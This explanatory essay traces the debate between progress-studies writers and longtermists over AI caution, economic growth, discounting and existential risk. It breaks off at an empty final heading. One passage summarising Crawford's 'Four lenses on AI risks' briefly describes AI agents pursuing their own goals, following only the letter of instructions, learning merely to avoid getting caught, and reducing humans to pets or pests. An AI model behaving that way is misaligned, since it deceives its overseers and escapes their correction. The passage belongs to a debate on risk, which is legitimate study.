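# The debate between progress studies and longtermists over AI safety and economic growth

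## Who are the two sides, and what do they agree on?

Progress studies is a loose movement of writers, economists, company founders and policy researchers who study how scientific, technological and economic progress happened and want more of it. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority, because most people who will ever live may live then. It developed largely within effective altruism, a movement whose members try to find, often by explicit calculation, how to do the most good with limited resources. Since about 2021, writers from the progress movement have argued with longtermists about how much caution about artificial intelligence would reduce economic growth, whether that reduction is worth accepting, and whether safety work is part of progress or slows it down.

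The two sides come from closely related communities. Clara Collier, an effective altruist who edits the magazine Asterisk, and Jason Crawford, the progress movement's main organiser, compared their movements in a 2024 exchange, *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It's a Constructive Dialogue!* Collier said both grew out of circles of Californian technologists and wonkish economists. Crawford added that both overlap with the rationalists, an online community devoted to clear reasoning.

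### The progress movement

The name "Progress Studies" dates from July 2019, when Patrick Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, and Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, proposed the discipline in The Atlantic. Cowen posted the central passages on his blog, Marginal Revolution, in *We need a new science of progress* (2019). They counted economic, technological, scientific, cultural and organisational gains as progress, and complained that scholars studied these separately. For example, research on how best to choose and train gifted students was spread across psychometrics, sociology, education research and economics, whose researchers often attend different conferences and publish in different journals.

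Collison and Cowen wanted a practical field, closer to medicine than to biology. *We Need a New Science of Progress* includes a calculation that explains much of the movement's urgency. If living standards rise by 1 percent a year, children reach adulthood about 35 percent better off than their parents. At 3 percent a year, they are about two and a half times as well off.

The first reactions were mostly hostile, according to an account by the blogger Scott Alexander that the Roots of Progress Institute quotes on its *Progress Conference 2026* page. Critics pointed out that historians already studied progress and business schools already studied innovation. The idea spread anyway, though more as a movement than as an academic subject. Collison keeps a list of what followed, which includes the magazine Works in Progress and a newsletter by the economist Matt Clancy.

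Crawford, a former software engineer and start-up founder, began writing about progress in 2017, according to Freethink's short profile *Jason Crawford*. In *2025 in review*, Crawford (2025) described how the Roots of Progress had grown in three years from "a guy and his blog" into an institute. It had trained 74 writers by the end of 2025, and its newsletter, The Roots of Progress, introduced 41 more in August 2026. Its yearly conference in Berkeley drew more than 350 people in 2025, and the institute planned for about 400 at the third conference, in October 2026. The movement is small, but people who make decisions about AI listen to it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios both spoke at the 2025 conference, and one of the institute's fellows, Dean Ball, helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan.

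Crawford groups the movement's aims into technology, policy and culture. Members want to advance technologies they think the world neglects, such as geothermal energy, supersonic flight, nanotechnology and treatments for ageing. In policy, they want faster construction permits, more housing, more skilled immigration, a nuclear regulator more willing to approve reactors, and experiments with new ways to fund research. On culture, Crawford would like every student to learn how industrial civilisation works and what it took to build, and would like more films about inventors and more science fiction set in a future people would want to live in.

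Culture matters so much to Crawford because he thinks the public's attitude to technology is one of the big causes of stagnation, the slowdown in technological and economic progress that progress writers date from about 1970. Airliners today, for example, fly no faster than those of the 1960s. Crawford complains that effective altruists rarely discuss public opinion.

People in the progress movement agree that growth is good, but their politics vary, so they can still disagree about AI regulation. Crawford lists libertarian-leaning advocates who see growth as a moral imperative, left-leaning "supply-side progressives" who want government to make housing and energy abundant, and right-leaning champions of American industry. The movement also includes housing campaigners, reformers of scientific institutions, and environmentalists who favor technological solutions. The Roots of Progress Institute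 quotes the political analyst Ruy Teixeira, who found more political variety at its 2025 conference than in the Democratic-leaning "abundance" circles that share many of the same policy goals.

### Effective altruism and its longtermist wing

In Crawford's telling, effective altruism developed through a chain of reasoning. The philosopher Peter Singer concluded that truly altruistic people would give most of their money to the very poor. Others used spreadsheets to work out which charities saved the most lives per dollar. Philosophers then asked why help should go only to people alive now, and someone noticed that if humanity dies out, no future people will exist.

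Collier disputes the order of events. By her account, concern about AI was there from the start and did not develop out of the work on charity. She describes separate groups active around 2007 to 2009. Will MacAskill and Toby Ord were starting a group at Oxford to promote giving to the global poor, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld were building the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Eliezer Yudkowsky was debating the economist Robin Hanson about whether a superintelligent AI would wipe out humanity. These groups came to work together and influenced one another, but they never fully merged.

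The longtermist argument depends on how much future benefits should count. Economists express this with a discount rate, the yearly rate at which a delayed benefit loses value. At a rate of 1 percent, saving a life 500 years from now is worth about 1/145 as much as saving one today, and at zero the two count equally. Longtermists set the rate for human well-being at or near zero. On that assumption, almost everything of value lies ahead, because the future might last millions of years.

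Longtermists therefore think the worst events are those that would permanently close off the future. They use the term "existential risk" for a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. An engineered virus that killed everyone would be an existential catastrophe, and so would a world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow. An earthquake that killed a million people would be terrible but not existential, because humanity would recover. Stagnation, which progress writers fear most, can also be an existential catastrophe if it is permanent.

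AI came to dominate that list because longtermists judged an AI catastrophe both likely and hard to survive. In The Precipice (2020), Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at about one in six. He put the chance of one caused by AI whose goals conflict with ours at about one in ten, the largest of any risk he considered. These figures are one philosopher's judgements, not measurements, and much of the later argument is about whether anyone can put numbers on such risks.

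Plenty of effective altruists are not longtermists. Collier, who is one of them, doubts that anyone can foresee the world a million years from now or has good ways to influence it. She still worries about AI because she thinks technologies of the next few decades could do a great deal to set civilisation's course. Not everyone in effective altruist debates favours a slowdown, meaning any deliberate delay of frontier AI development, from agreed pacing to a full pause. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, an essay from those debates, argues that the long-run effects of speeding AI up or slowing it down are too uncertain to justify large, concrete harms to people alive today. A person can therefore care about the far future without wanting a slowdown.

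### Shared ground and opposed diagnoses

In 2021, Max Daniel, a longtermist then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, compared the two outlooks. Daniel called the sketch somewhat cartoonish, but Crawford accepted it as a good description. According to Daniel, the camps mostly agree about the past. Both see the Industrial Revolution as an enormous gain for human well-being that most people undervalue. But a longtermist listing the most consequential events in history would add the Manhattan Project and the hydrogen bomb, which first gave humanity the means to destroy itself.

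Progress writers see science slowing down and ideas becoming harder to find, and they fear that progress, which they consider the best thing that ever happened to humanity, could peter out. Longtermists worry more that people will mismanage progress than that it will stop. Daniel thought his own side was more confident that progress would speed up anyway, above all because of AI. Crawford draws the same contrast. He notes that for most of history, bursts of invention were brief and then died away, and that the Industrial Revolution was the first that kept going. Anyone who reads history that way will think growth is fragile and that people must keep pushing it forward. Someone who instead thinks that nobody can do more than slightly delay growth will see an extra decade or two to prepare as precious.

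The gap shows in forecasts of AI's economic effects. New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026) includes a summary of a talk in which Cowen expected AI to raise growth from about 2 percent a year to about 2.5 percent, because human bottlenecks limit its effect. Cowen had already given one reason for slow progress in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025). Less productive sectors tend to take up a growing share of an economy, and many of them, especially those that government runs or subsidises, will be slow to use AI well. By contrast, a commenter on *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, an essay on an effective altruist forum, expected growth comfortably above 5 percent a year even if AI stopped getting more intelligent in 2027, because people would keep adapting it to uses such as robotics.

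An economy growing at 2 percent a year doubles in 35 years, at 2.5 percent in 28, and at 5 percent in 14. On Cowen's figure, AI gives a sluggish economy a welcome boost, whereas on the commenter's it ends stagnation within a few years, and there is much less reason to fear that a little caution would lose us the gains. Cowen is keener to press ahead even though his forecast is more modest. His forecast and his eagerness are consistent, since people who expect AI to transform everything quickly have more to fear as well as more to hope for.

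Not all progress writers share Cowen's modest view of AI. After six weeks of building software with an AI coding agent, Crawford (2026) wrote that it was now impossible to miss that the technology would change the world. Alexander found the mood at the movement's first conference, in 2024, more subdued than he had expected. Most people he talked to there worried about AI safety and did not know where AI was heading, but most still supported it, which he attributed to a general loyalty to progress.

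The two camps agree on at least one strategy, differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones instead of speeding up or slowing down everything. Collier's example is steering inventors towards vaccines for neglected tropical diseases and away from tools that could help someone make a bioweapon. She traces the term to the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, who assumed that bans could not stop dangerous technologies and asked whether people could at least influence the order in which they arrived. Crawford agrees that society can and should steer technology in this way, but he doubts whether anyone can tell in advance which technologies will prove protective.

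The two camps sometimes want the same invention. Far-ultraviolet lamps can kill germs in the air of an occupied room, and effective altruists want them as a defence against a future pandemic, perhaps an engineered one. Crawford, who also wants to reduce rare disasters, looks forward to a world with almost no colds or flu. The camps also share a funder. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of effective altruist causes, gave Crawford a grant, and under its new name, Coefficient Giving, it is one of the sponsors of the Roots of Progress Institute's 2026 conference.

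The investor Mike McCormick has joked that progress is "EA for neoliberals". *The Crux*, an undated essay by a progress writer, takes the joke half seriously and warns against describing the debate as a war between people driving history forward and people trying to halt it. It points out that nobody would favour faster technology if we knew it would soon bring the apocalypse, or oppose it if we knew it would prevent one. Since we know neither, the practical disagreement is over whether to move somewhat faster or somewhat slower. That difference is modest for most technologies, but it matters far more for AI, which one side sees as a remedy for stagnation and the other sees as the most likely cause of a permanent disaster.

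### The main exchanges

- **2018:** Cowen publishes *Stubborn Attachments*, a moral case for sustained economic growth.
- **2021:** Crawford asks longtermists to help him find the exact point on which the two camps disagree.
- **2022:** Crawford argues that safety is one part of progress.
- **2023:** Cowen makes the case for going ahead with AI, and the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner answers in For Our Posterity's *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*.
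- **2024:** Collier and Crawford publish their dialogue in Asterisk.
- **March 2026:** Cowen warns in The Free Press against government brakes on AI that America's enemies would not apply.
- **September 2026:** Matthew Yglesias, in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, takes up Cowen's challenge to people worried about AI to make predictions an investor could use, and reports that their tips have mostly been bullish.

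## If the future matters, should growth or survival come first?

Tyler Cowen and the longtermists start from nearly the same moral premise. In *Stubborn Attachments* (2018), Cowen argued that the well-being of people centuries from now counts as much as ours, and concluded that societies should maximise economic growth. Longtermists accept the premise but conclude that societies should put avoiding extinction first. Much of the disagreement stems from different forecasts of how long humanity will last and how long growth can continue.

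### Cowen's case for growth

Cowen discussed the book's argument with Rob Wiblin, then director of research at the effective altruist careers charity 80,000 Hours, in Conversations with Tyler's *Rob Wiblin interviews Tyler on Stubborn Attachments* (2018). Like longtermists, he sets the discount rate for well-being at about zero. Discounting suits a firm's cash flows, he said, but a society that discounted lives at 5 or 7 percent a year could end up valuing a nickel today above the world's survival some centuries from now. He argued that if astronauts travelled close to the speed of light and returned in the distant future having hardly aged, nobody would take less care of them because their ship was faster.

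If the distant future counts in full, small differences in growth matter enormously because they compound. Over 100 years, growth of 2 percent a year multiplies income by about 7.2, and growth of 3 percent multiplies it by about 19.2, so the extra percentage point makes people more than two and a half times as rich. Cowen said that if our ancestors had accepted growth one point lower for the past thousand years, we would all live in extreme poverty and die at around 40.

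Almost every policy makes some people worse off, and economists have no agreed way to weigh their losses against other people's gains. Cowen thinks compounding growth makes this problem matter much less over several generations, since a society three to five times as rich as another is plainly the better one to live in.

In the book, Cowen measures growth by "Wealth Plus", which adds leisure, unpaid household work and the natural environment to GDP. By this measure, a country that raised its output by exhausting its workers and polluting its air might not have grown at all. He also argues that growth must be sustainable, which rules out a boom that ends in collapse, and that people have rights that no gain in growth can override. He told Wiblin that some acts are simply wrong and that societies should maximise growth without committing them, but he described this part of his view as more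 a placeholder than a theory.

Cowen takes catastrophe seriously. Early drafts of the book had much more on existential risk, but he cut it after other writers covered the subject. He thinks growth and safety usually go together, because a poor country can't defend itself or pay for the science that might one day deflect an asteroid. He also thinks most people can find a way to add to growth, while few would know where to start on preventing nuclear war. Wiblin answered that people already earn money by making the economy grow, so someone who wants to help civilisation survive might do more good by working on a threat that few others are paid to reduce.

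### How much safety must a delay buy?

The longtermist reply predates Cowen's book. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Nick Bostrom considered how many people could live if humanity spread through space, and how many of those lives would be lost with each year of delay. He concluded that reducing existential risk should take priority over developing technology quickly, because a delay loses only a few years of a very long future, whereas extinction loses all of it. By his estimate, cutting existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

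Suppose humanity could last *T* years and every year is worth the same. A one-year delay then loses 1/*T* of the future's value, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 1/*T*.

| If humanity could last | A one-year delay must cut extinction risk by more than | A ten-year delay must cut it by more than |
|---|---|---|
| 700 years | 0.14 percentage points | 1.4 percentage points |
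| 1,000 years | 0.1 percentage points | 1 percentage point |
| 10,000 years | 0.01 percentage points | 0.1 percentage points |
| 1 billion years | one in a billion | one in 100 million |

Bostrom's figure belongs with the bottom row, since 1 percent of a billion years is 10 million. Cowen's estimates are near the top. He told Wiblin that his most likely scenario was a world of about 10 billion people lasting "for centuries", not for 50,000 years. On the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The Great Reset* in 2020, he recalled once estimating, half in jest, that we had 700 or 800 years left. His reason is that a major war, though unlikely in any one year, will come eventually, and weapons keep getting cheaper.

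Cowen acknowledged on the podcast that his argument depends on a time horizon that is neither too long nor too short. Growth has no time to compound if civilisation is about to end, but if civilisation could last almost indefinitely, people should care about little except safety.

His forecast may not settle the matter, because it gives the most likely figure and the average could be far higher. Suppose humanity has a 99 percent chance of lasting 700 years and a 1 percent chance of lasting a billion. The average is then about 10 million years, and a one-year delay is worthwhile if it cuts extinction risk by one in 10 million. Cowen refuses to let remote possibilities dominate in this way. He compares such reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of heaven justifies a life of faith, and says we need an ethics that works for humans on earth. Yet when Wiblin asked about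 pessimism, Cowen reasoned from averages himself, saying that progress would still carry the dominant weight even if there were a 37 percent chance of long-run decline. A 63 percent chance is very different from a 1 percent chance, but the case for growth then depends on how small a chance must be before he disregards it.

Even with a 700-year horizon, lowering extinction risk by 3 percentage points would be worth about 20 years of delay. To reject a slowdown, Cowen also has to believe that it would add little safety, and he seems to. When he and Wiblin discussed nuclear weapons, he compared halting technology to slamming on the brakes of a car that would then skid off a cliff.

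### Can growth compound for ever?

The table treats every year as equally valuable, which leaves out something important to Cowen's case. Jason Crawford raised this objection in the discussion below Max Daniel's *Progress studies vs. longtermist EA* (2021). Crawford hopes civilisation will last millions or billions of years, so he cannot rely on Cowen's short horizon. But he did not see why anyone would count the loss from slower progress as a fixed number of years when the growth rate itself changes.

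Bostrom's argument loses nearly all its force if income grows by 2 percent a year forever and the value of life rises in step with it. A one-year delay would then make every later year about 2 percent poorer than it would have been. This reduces the value of the future by about 2 percent, however long the future is, so the delay is worthwhile only if it cuts extinction risk by at least about 2 percentage points.

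Daniel replied that they are physically impossible. If demand for power kept growing at its current rate, humanity would need the sun's entire output in about 1,350 years and that of every star in the Milky Way in about 2,450. Growth at familiar rates must therefore end within thousands of years, if not hundreds. A civilisation that starts a year late would then reach the same ceiling a year late, so it would again lose only one year out of *T*.

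Crawford doubted that anyone could see so far ahead. Perhaps value depends more on how people arrange things than on how much matter or energy they use, in which case the ceiling could be much higher. Daniel thought this was possible, but he also thought that anything of value would involve processing information, which takes energy.

Cowen's expectations support Daniel's argument. When Wiblin asked whether technology could make life a hundred or a thousand times better, Cowen doubted it and suggested that life might become twice as good and quite a bit longer. If well-being levels off at twice today's, a delay only postpones the gain, even if measured income keeps rising. Cowen thought further gains could come from having more happy people, but he expected the world to end before that process finished.

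Daniel accepts, however, that the growth rate matters a great deal if civilisation lasts only a few centuries. Over 500 years, income doubles about 21 times at 3 percent growth and about 14 times at 2 percent, so the faster rate leaves people roughly 100 times richer. The case for putting growth first is strongest if civilisation will end before growth would have to stop.

### Crawford's road trip

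That same week, in *Help me find the crux between EA/XR and Progress Studies* (2021), Crawford asked longtermists what the source of the disagreement was. He pictured humanity in a car on the highway of progress. Everyone in the debate agrees that the trip is good, and that faster is better as long as the car doesn't crash. Longtermists think the car is out of control and want a firmer grip on the wheel before anyone accelerates. Progress writers think the car is already slowing down and want to regain speed, with better steering as a second priority.

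Crawford had four questions:

- Is any cost too high to pay for a reduction in existential risk?
- Do longtermists consider new technology good unless someone shows it to be dangerous, or the reverse?
- They often want moral and social progress to come first, but what would that look like in practice?
- What do they make of the many passengers who want to stop the car or turn it round?

On the second question, he found less opposition than he expected. Most people who replied thought technological progress was good, or at worst neutral, except in a few dangerous fields. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, told Crawford in Daniel's thread that he favoured progress in general and opposed it only in areas such as artificial general intelligence and some kinds of biology.

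The third question got vaguer answers. Commenters suggested voting reform, better decision-making in large institutions, and more concern for animals and future people, but some admitted that they had no clear programme. One commenter did not think much about the passengers who want to turn back. That answer is unlikely to have reassured Crawford, who sees public hostility to technology as a major threat.

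His first question led to the sharpest exchange. Crawford suspected longtermists of falling for "Pascal's mugging", a thought experiment in which an unarmed mugger asks for your wallet and promises an enormous reward in return. You think he is almost certainly lying, but he can always name a reward so large that multiplying it by the tiny chance he is telling the truth still gives a huge number. Someone who decides strictly by expected value would therefore hand over the wallet. In Crawford's example of the reasoning he distrusts, an action with a one-in-a-million chance of affecting 10<sup>15</sup> future people would count as much as helping a billion people for certain, and would outrank almost anything we could do for people alive now.

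Several commenters replied that existential risk is much larger than that. Toby Ord's estimate for this century is one in six, and one commenter on Crawford's post guessed that AI safety researchers as a group could lower the risk by about 3 percentage points. Crawford answered that what matters is how much a particular action changes the risk, not how large the risk is.

He was right about that, and the philosopher Elliott Thornley has since made the same argument from the other side. In *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, Thornley (2026) argues that people who work on AI safety cannot answer the charge of Pascal's mugging by pointing to a high risk of disaster. Thornley imagines a mugger who offers to save everyone from hell, in a world where everyone has a 50 percent chance of going there. The danger is large, but paying the mugger would barely reduce it. Thornley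 still thinks many individuals have a good enough chance of reducing AI risk.

Small probabilities are also a normal part of safety work. The essay *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* gives the example of airline pilots, who train for engine failures that cause a fatal crash less than once in a million flights, and nobody thinks they are being fooled. One of Crawford's commenters noted that a progress campaigner faces the same difficulty as a safety researcher, because one person's work might raise world growth by a ten-millionth of a percent, which looks valuable only after centuries of compounding. Crawford's charge is fair against someone who bets everything on a one-in-a-trillion chance, but it is much weaker against a whole field that might lower a substantial risk by a few tenths of a percentage point.

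Crawford did find one awkward implication of Bostrom's reasoning, which is that cutting risk by a thousandth of a percentage point would justify a delay of 10,000 years. One commenter accepted this in principle but doubted that anyone could identify so small a change in practice. Another would not make such an extreme trade, and pointed out that Bostrom himself rejects them too. Evidently, not all longtermists accept every trade that the arithmetic would justify.

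Few of them wanted to slow technology in general. In 2021, commenters mostly thought that funding AI alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, would do far more good than a broad attempt to slow a technology that someone else would develop. Safety work was also underfunded. A questioner in an earlier discussion, *AMA Jason Crawford, The Roots of Progress*, put spending on AI safety at well under $100 million a year, compared with more than $1 trillion on research and development worldwide. In such a small field, the first extra dollars should achieve a lot. Crawford was happy to support AI safety research, better precautions in biology laboratories and even a short moratorium on a particular technology. He objected only to the idea that people should stop trying to speed up progress.

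Crawford also has a moral disagreement with longtermists that no forecast would settle. He cares more about people who exist than about people who might, and wrote in Daniel's thread that he is not an altruist but more of an enlightened egoist. About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.7 percent of everyone alive. If advanced AI would save them all, which is an extreme assumption, a one-year delay would have to cut extinction risk by more than 0.7 percentage points to be worth it for people now living. That is a much stricter test than any in the table, though a slowdown that removed 3 points of risk would still justify a delay of about four years.

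### What economic models add

The calculations so far treat growth and risk as separate, but growth could make the world safer. One of Crawford's commenters recommended *Existential Risk and Growth*, a paper by Leopold Aschenbrenner that he later developed with the economist Philip Trammell. The paper argues that as people get richer, another dollar of consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so a rich society is willing to spend a larger share of its income on safety. Risk may therefore rise as technology becomes more dangerous, then fall as society buys more protection.

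On this view, faster growth can shorten the dangerous period. Suppose the danger lasts until people are 7.2 times as rich as today, with a 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year until then. At 2 percent growth, the period lasts 100 years and the total risk is about 9.5 percent. At 3 percent, it lasts 67 years and the risk is about 6.5 percent. This reasoning holds if each year spent with dangerous technology carries a risk, as with a nuclear standoff. But if the risk comes from building a particular machine, building it sooner does not reduce the risk and may leave less time to prepare. The richer society must also spend the money on safety, which rival countries may fail to do.

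In *The AI Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford growth economist Charles Jones examines the choice more directly, weighing the growth AI could bring against the chance that it kills everyone. In a simple version, AI raises income by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent chance each year of human extinction, and people today value a year of life at six times a year's consumption. Each year of running the AI then gains 10 percent of consumption and loses 1 percent of expected life. The gain is larger at first, but society should switch the AI off once a year of life is worth more than ten times a year's consumption.

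How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra money loses its value:

- **Each doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being** (logarithmic utility). Society should run the AI for 40 years. People end up about 55 times as rich, and accept a one-in-three chance that everyone dies along the way.
- **Extra income loses its value faster** (a curvature of 2, in economists' terms, where the logarithmic case is 1). Society should stop after about four and a half years, having accepted a risk of about 4 percent.
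- **It loses its value faster still** (a curvature of 3). Society should stop after less than two and a half years, at a risk of about 2 percent.

In the second case, well-being can rise at most one-sixth above today's level, so even infinite wealth would not justify a one-off gamble with more than a one-in-seven chance of extinction. Two people can therefore agree on what AI will do to growth and how dangerous it is, and still disagree about whether to build it, because they differ on how much good more money does for people who are already well off.

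Better health does not lose its value in the same way, since it gives people more years in which to enjoy what they have. If AI doubled the remaining lifespan of everyone alive, a person who cared only about living longer would accept up to a 50 percent chance of immediate death to get it. The strongest argument for taking risks with AI may therefore rest on its medical benefits rather than its economic ones.

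In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) looks at how soon the economic gains from AI might come. US income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, even as electricity, antibiotics and the internet arrived. AI could break that pattern, but "weak links" will probably slow its effect on growth. Production involves many tasks that depend on one another, and the ones machines cannot do hold back the rest. A desktop computer today has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet the economist using it is nowhere near 100 million times as productive, because someone still has to decide what to calculate.

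In the article's simple model, if machines could do tasks that make up a share *s* of the economy in unlimited quantities, total output would rise by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*). The Journal of Economic Perspectives published the article in summer 2026, and its managing editor, Timothy Taylor, discusses the case of software in *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (Conversable Economist, 2026). Software accounts for about 2 percent of the US economy, so in this model unlimited free software would raise output by only about 2 percent. If machines could do the same for a third of the economy, output would rise by half. Jones thinks growth could eventually exceed 5 percent a year, but only once AI has removed nearly all the weak links, which may take decades.

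The dangers may come sooner. Jones points out that when a chain is only as strong as its weakest link, an attacker needs to break only one link. An AI that was superhuman at programming and mediocre at everything else might add little to growth, but it could help someone hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. Jones finished the article before Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, approached him about a job. He has been on leave from Stanford as a paid Anthropic employee since 30 June 2026.

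If Jones is right about the timing, a slowdown in the next few years would reduce output only slightly at first, while the risks it guards against could already be serious. The slowdown would still delay the later boom and any medical advances that depended on more capable AI. Taylor suspects that such advances, and cleaner energy, could matter more to human well-being than AI's effect on GDP.

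## Is safety a part of progress or a brake on it?

In Aschenbrenner's and Jones's models, a society gains safety by giving up consumption or growth. Jason Crawford thinks this framing misses that people who make a technology safer are making progress, just as they are when they make it faster or cheaper.

Crawford developed the idea in a 2022 essay, *Towards a philosophy of safety*, which describes safety as one dimension of progress, alongside speed, cost and power. His main example is drug trials. They cost money and delay new medicines, but he argues that it would be wrong to call them opposed to medical progress, because learning how to test drugs was itself a medical advance.

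Safety still involves trade-offs, which Crawford treats like any others in engineering. A designer who already has the best available mix of speed, price and safety can improve one only by giving up some of another. New technology can improve all of them at once. Electric light, for example, was brighter, more convenient and less likely to start a fire than gas light.

He thinks people get these trade-offs wrong in both directions. The burdens of airport screening and research ethics review seem to him to far outweigh the benefits, while laboratories may do too little to keep pathogens from escaping. People make these mistakes partly because some risks are easier to see than others. Everyone hears about a plane crash. If security queues persuade travellers to drive instead, more of them die on the roads, but nobody connects those deaths with the airport. People blame a regulator for approving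 a harmful drug, but rarely for the deaths that a blocked drug would have prevented.

Crawford's other main claims are that safety never comes automatically and that no single device provides it. People have to build several layers of protection, which engineers call defence in depth, so that when one fails another may hold. His favourite example is the history of fire.

### How electricity became safe

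Crawford tells part of that history in *Progress happens because solutions create new problems to solve*, a chapter of The Techno-Humanist Manifesto, a book-length statement of his philosophy. He finished publishing the manifesto online in 2025 and expects MIT Press to publish a revised version in early 2027.

People welcomed electric light partly because it did away with open flames, but at first electricity caused more fires. Insurers suffered heavy losses in buildings they had thought safe, and some suspected a wave of arson. By the early 1890s they had traced the fires to exposed wiring, unsafe heating elements and other shoddy equipment. One insurance executive recalled that petroleum had caused terrible fires in the 1850s, until people understood it well enough to write rules for its use. He proposed doing the same for electricity.

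The insurance companies sponsored a testing organisation, Underwriters Laboratories (UL). Its engineers measured the copper and rubber in electrical wire, bent and stretched it, and put it under water to see whether current leaked. They also tested for misuse by careless customers and "mischievous boys". One manufacturer planned to sell a toaster for ten cents. The engineers stood it on a pine board with a square of asbestos in place of the bread, and within six minutes it was in flames.

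UL bought goods in shops and inspected hundreds of factories rather than relying on samples that manufacturers chose to send. Customers came to trust its label enough to pay noticeably more for products that carried it, which gave manufacturers a reason to pay for testing. By 1923 UL had tested more than 35,000 types of electrical appliance and was labelling over half a billion items a year. Today arson causes more fires in America than either electronics or appliances do.

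Testing was only one layer of fire safety. Crawford describes the others in *No silver bullet*, a January 2026 essay for The Roots of Progress. Steam pumps and hydrants delivered more water, and cities replaced rowdy volunteers with trained fire departments. Telephones and smoke alarms led to faster responses. Builders switched from wood to brick and concrete. After deadly fires in a Chicago theatre in 1903 and a New York garment factory in 1911, safety codes required adequate exits and doors that opened outwards.

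The story supports Crawford's claim that safety takes inventive technical work, which histories of progress often leave out. It also shows that people learned from real fires. According to a history he quotes, before UL built its testing furnace, "the conflagrations themselves were the sole laboratories for severe tests". Insurers had a strong reason to learn from these fires because they paid for the damage, and they had thousands to study.

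### What the first readers objected to

Many commenters on the 2022 draft thought Crawford had been too kind to safety. One found it odd that he hadn't discussed "safetyism", the habit of making exaggerated demands for safety. Another said that people often overstate or invent risks, and that this was the main source of objections to progress. Crawford had written that there was no reason to stop improving safety as long as any risk remained. A third reader replied that safety, like everything else, has diminishing returns, and that believing every little helps leads societies to nonsensical regulation.

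A fourth reader argued that an agency can make people less safe by trying to protect them. He thought the biggest obstacle in biosecurity was the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), because without its delays people could have had Covid vaccines by spring 2020.

In revising the essay, Crawford added the discussion of trade-offs and the examples of excessive caution, and he cut the sentence about remaining risk down to the claim that there is more progress to be made. The revision answers the complaint that he had ignored trade-offs, but it lacks what people arguing about AI most need, a method for telling an exaggerated risk from a real one.

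The most important exchange was about trial and error. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who wrote Permissionless Innovation, recommended the work of the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued that societies become safer by trying things and correcting their mistakes, so a rule that forbids any trial without proof of safety leaves existing dangers in place. Crawford largely agreed, but made an exception for catastrophes. With an existential risk, he wrote, there is "literally no way to learn or recover from mistakes", and the worse the risk, the more people must plan ahead.

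This is a large exception. Most of Crawford's historical examples, including UL, are cases of learning from disasters, and longtermists worry about AI because they think the first disaster could leave no chance to learn from it. Crawford acknowledges this problem and argues that as technology grows more powerful, people have to anticipate dangers before experience reveals them. He also admits that foresight has limits, since nobody guessed at first that X-rays were harmful.

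### Applying the idea to AI

Crawford's *Four lenses on AI risks* (March 2023) considers AI as four kinds of thing. As software, it will have bugs, some of which will appear only once people are using it. As a complex system, it may seem stable and then fail suddenly, as financial markets do. As an agent acting on someone's behalf, it may pursue its own goals or follow only the letter of its instructions, and if taught to follow rules, it may learn only to avoid getting caught. Finally, it may resemble a far more advanced culture or a more intelligent species, in which case humans might end up as pets, livestock or pests.

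Crawford said he had no solutions yet. His historical method suits some descriptions of AI much better than others. Engineers have long experience with buggy software, and laws and audits help to control dishonest agents, but nobody has experience of sharing the planet with a more intelligent species. Crawford suggested that how much people worry about extinction depends on whether they find the comparison of AI to such a species far-fetched or obvious.

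He was still unsure what to say about the subject as a whole. In *Jason's links and tweets, 2023-04-05*, he wrote that he had posted an essay called "Wizards and prophets of AI", decided to rewrite it, and put its main argument on Twitter instead. He got so many replies that he no longer knew what to write.

By June, Crawford had taken a position in *A plea for solutionism on AI safety*, which addresses readers who love technology and whose first reaction to talk of AI doom is anger. He asks them to reject both complacency and defeatism in favor of solutionism, which means admitting that a problem is real and setting out to solve it. He says they can take the risk seriously without believing that AI will develop hostile goals, because ordinary bugs could cause disasters once software runs power plants, cargo ships and financial markets.

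Crawford understands why some readers distrust safety campaigns. Opponents of new technologies have long invoked safety to block them. In the 1820s, before any passenger locomotive service existed, one British writer hoped Parliament would limit trains to eight or nine miles an hour. People with sincere concerns also often end up allied with companies that want to keep competitors out. Crawford still wants to reform this culture of caution without abolishing it.

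He also argued on political grounds that, because the public was already worried, governments would adopt a plan that stops AI development if nobody offered one that lets it continue. He feared that AI would be regulated like nuclear power, where in his view regulators approve nothing and progress stalls for decades. He preferred the example of self-driving cars, which companies were testing and introducing step by step.

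Four months later the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which took nearly the opposite approach. He lists the movement's enemies, which he says are bad ideas and not bad people, including "existential risk", "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "risk management". He also says that slowing AI will cause preventable deaths, which he calls a form of murder. A hostile review, OnlySky's *The blind, dangerous enthusiasm of a 'Techno-Optimist'*, summarised the manifesto as saying that technology is a pure blessing which nobody should regulate or hold back. A more sympathetic reply, *Techno-humanism is techno-optimism for the 21st century*, compared techno-optimism to early economic theories, which were often right for their own time but sometimes disastrously wrong for ours.

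Crawford and Andreessen both want much more technology and fear that regulators will stifle it. But Andreessen lists risk management among his enemies, whereas Crawford regards it as part of an engineer's job. Before Andreessen's manifesto appeared, one of Crawford's readers complained that Crawford was arguing with imaginary opponents, since nobody wanted to abandon safety entirely. The reader said critics of AI regulation opposed too much safety too soon, and the wrong kind of safety, because nobody can work out the details of good safeguards before the technology develops. That position is more careful than Andreessen's, but it leaves open how people would know when stronger safeguards were needed.

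### Which rules for AI?

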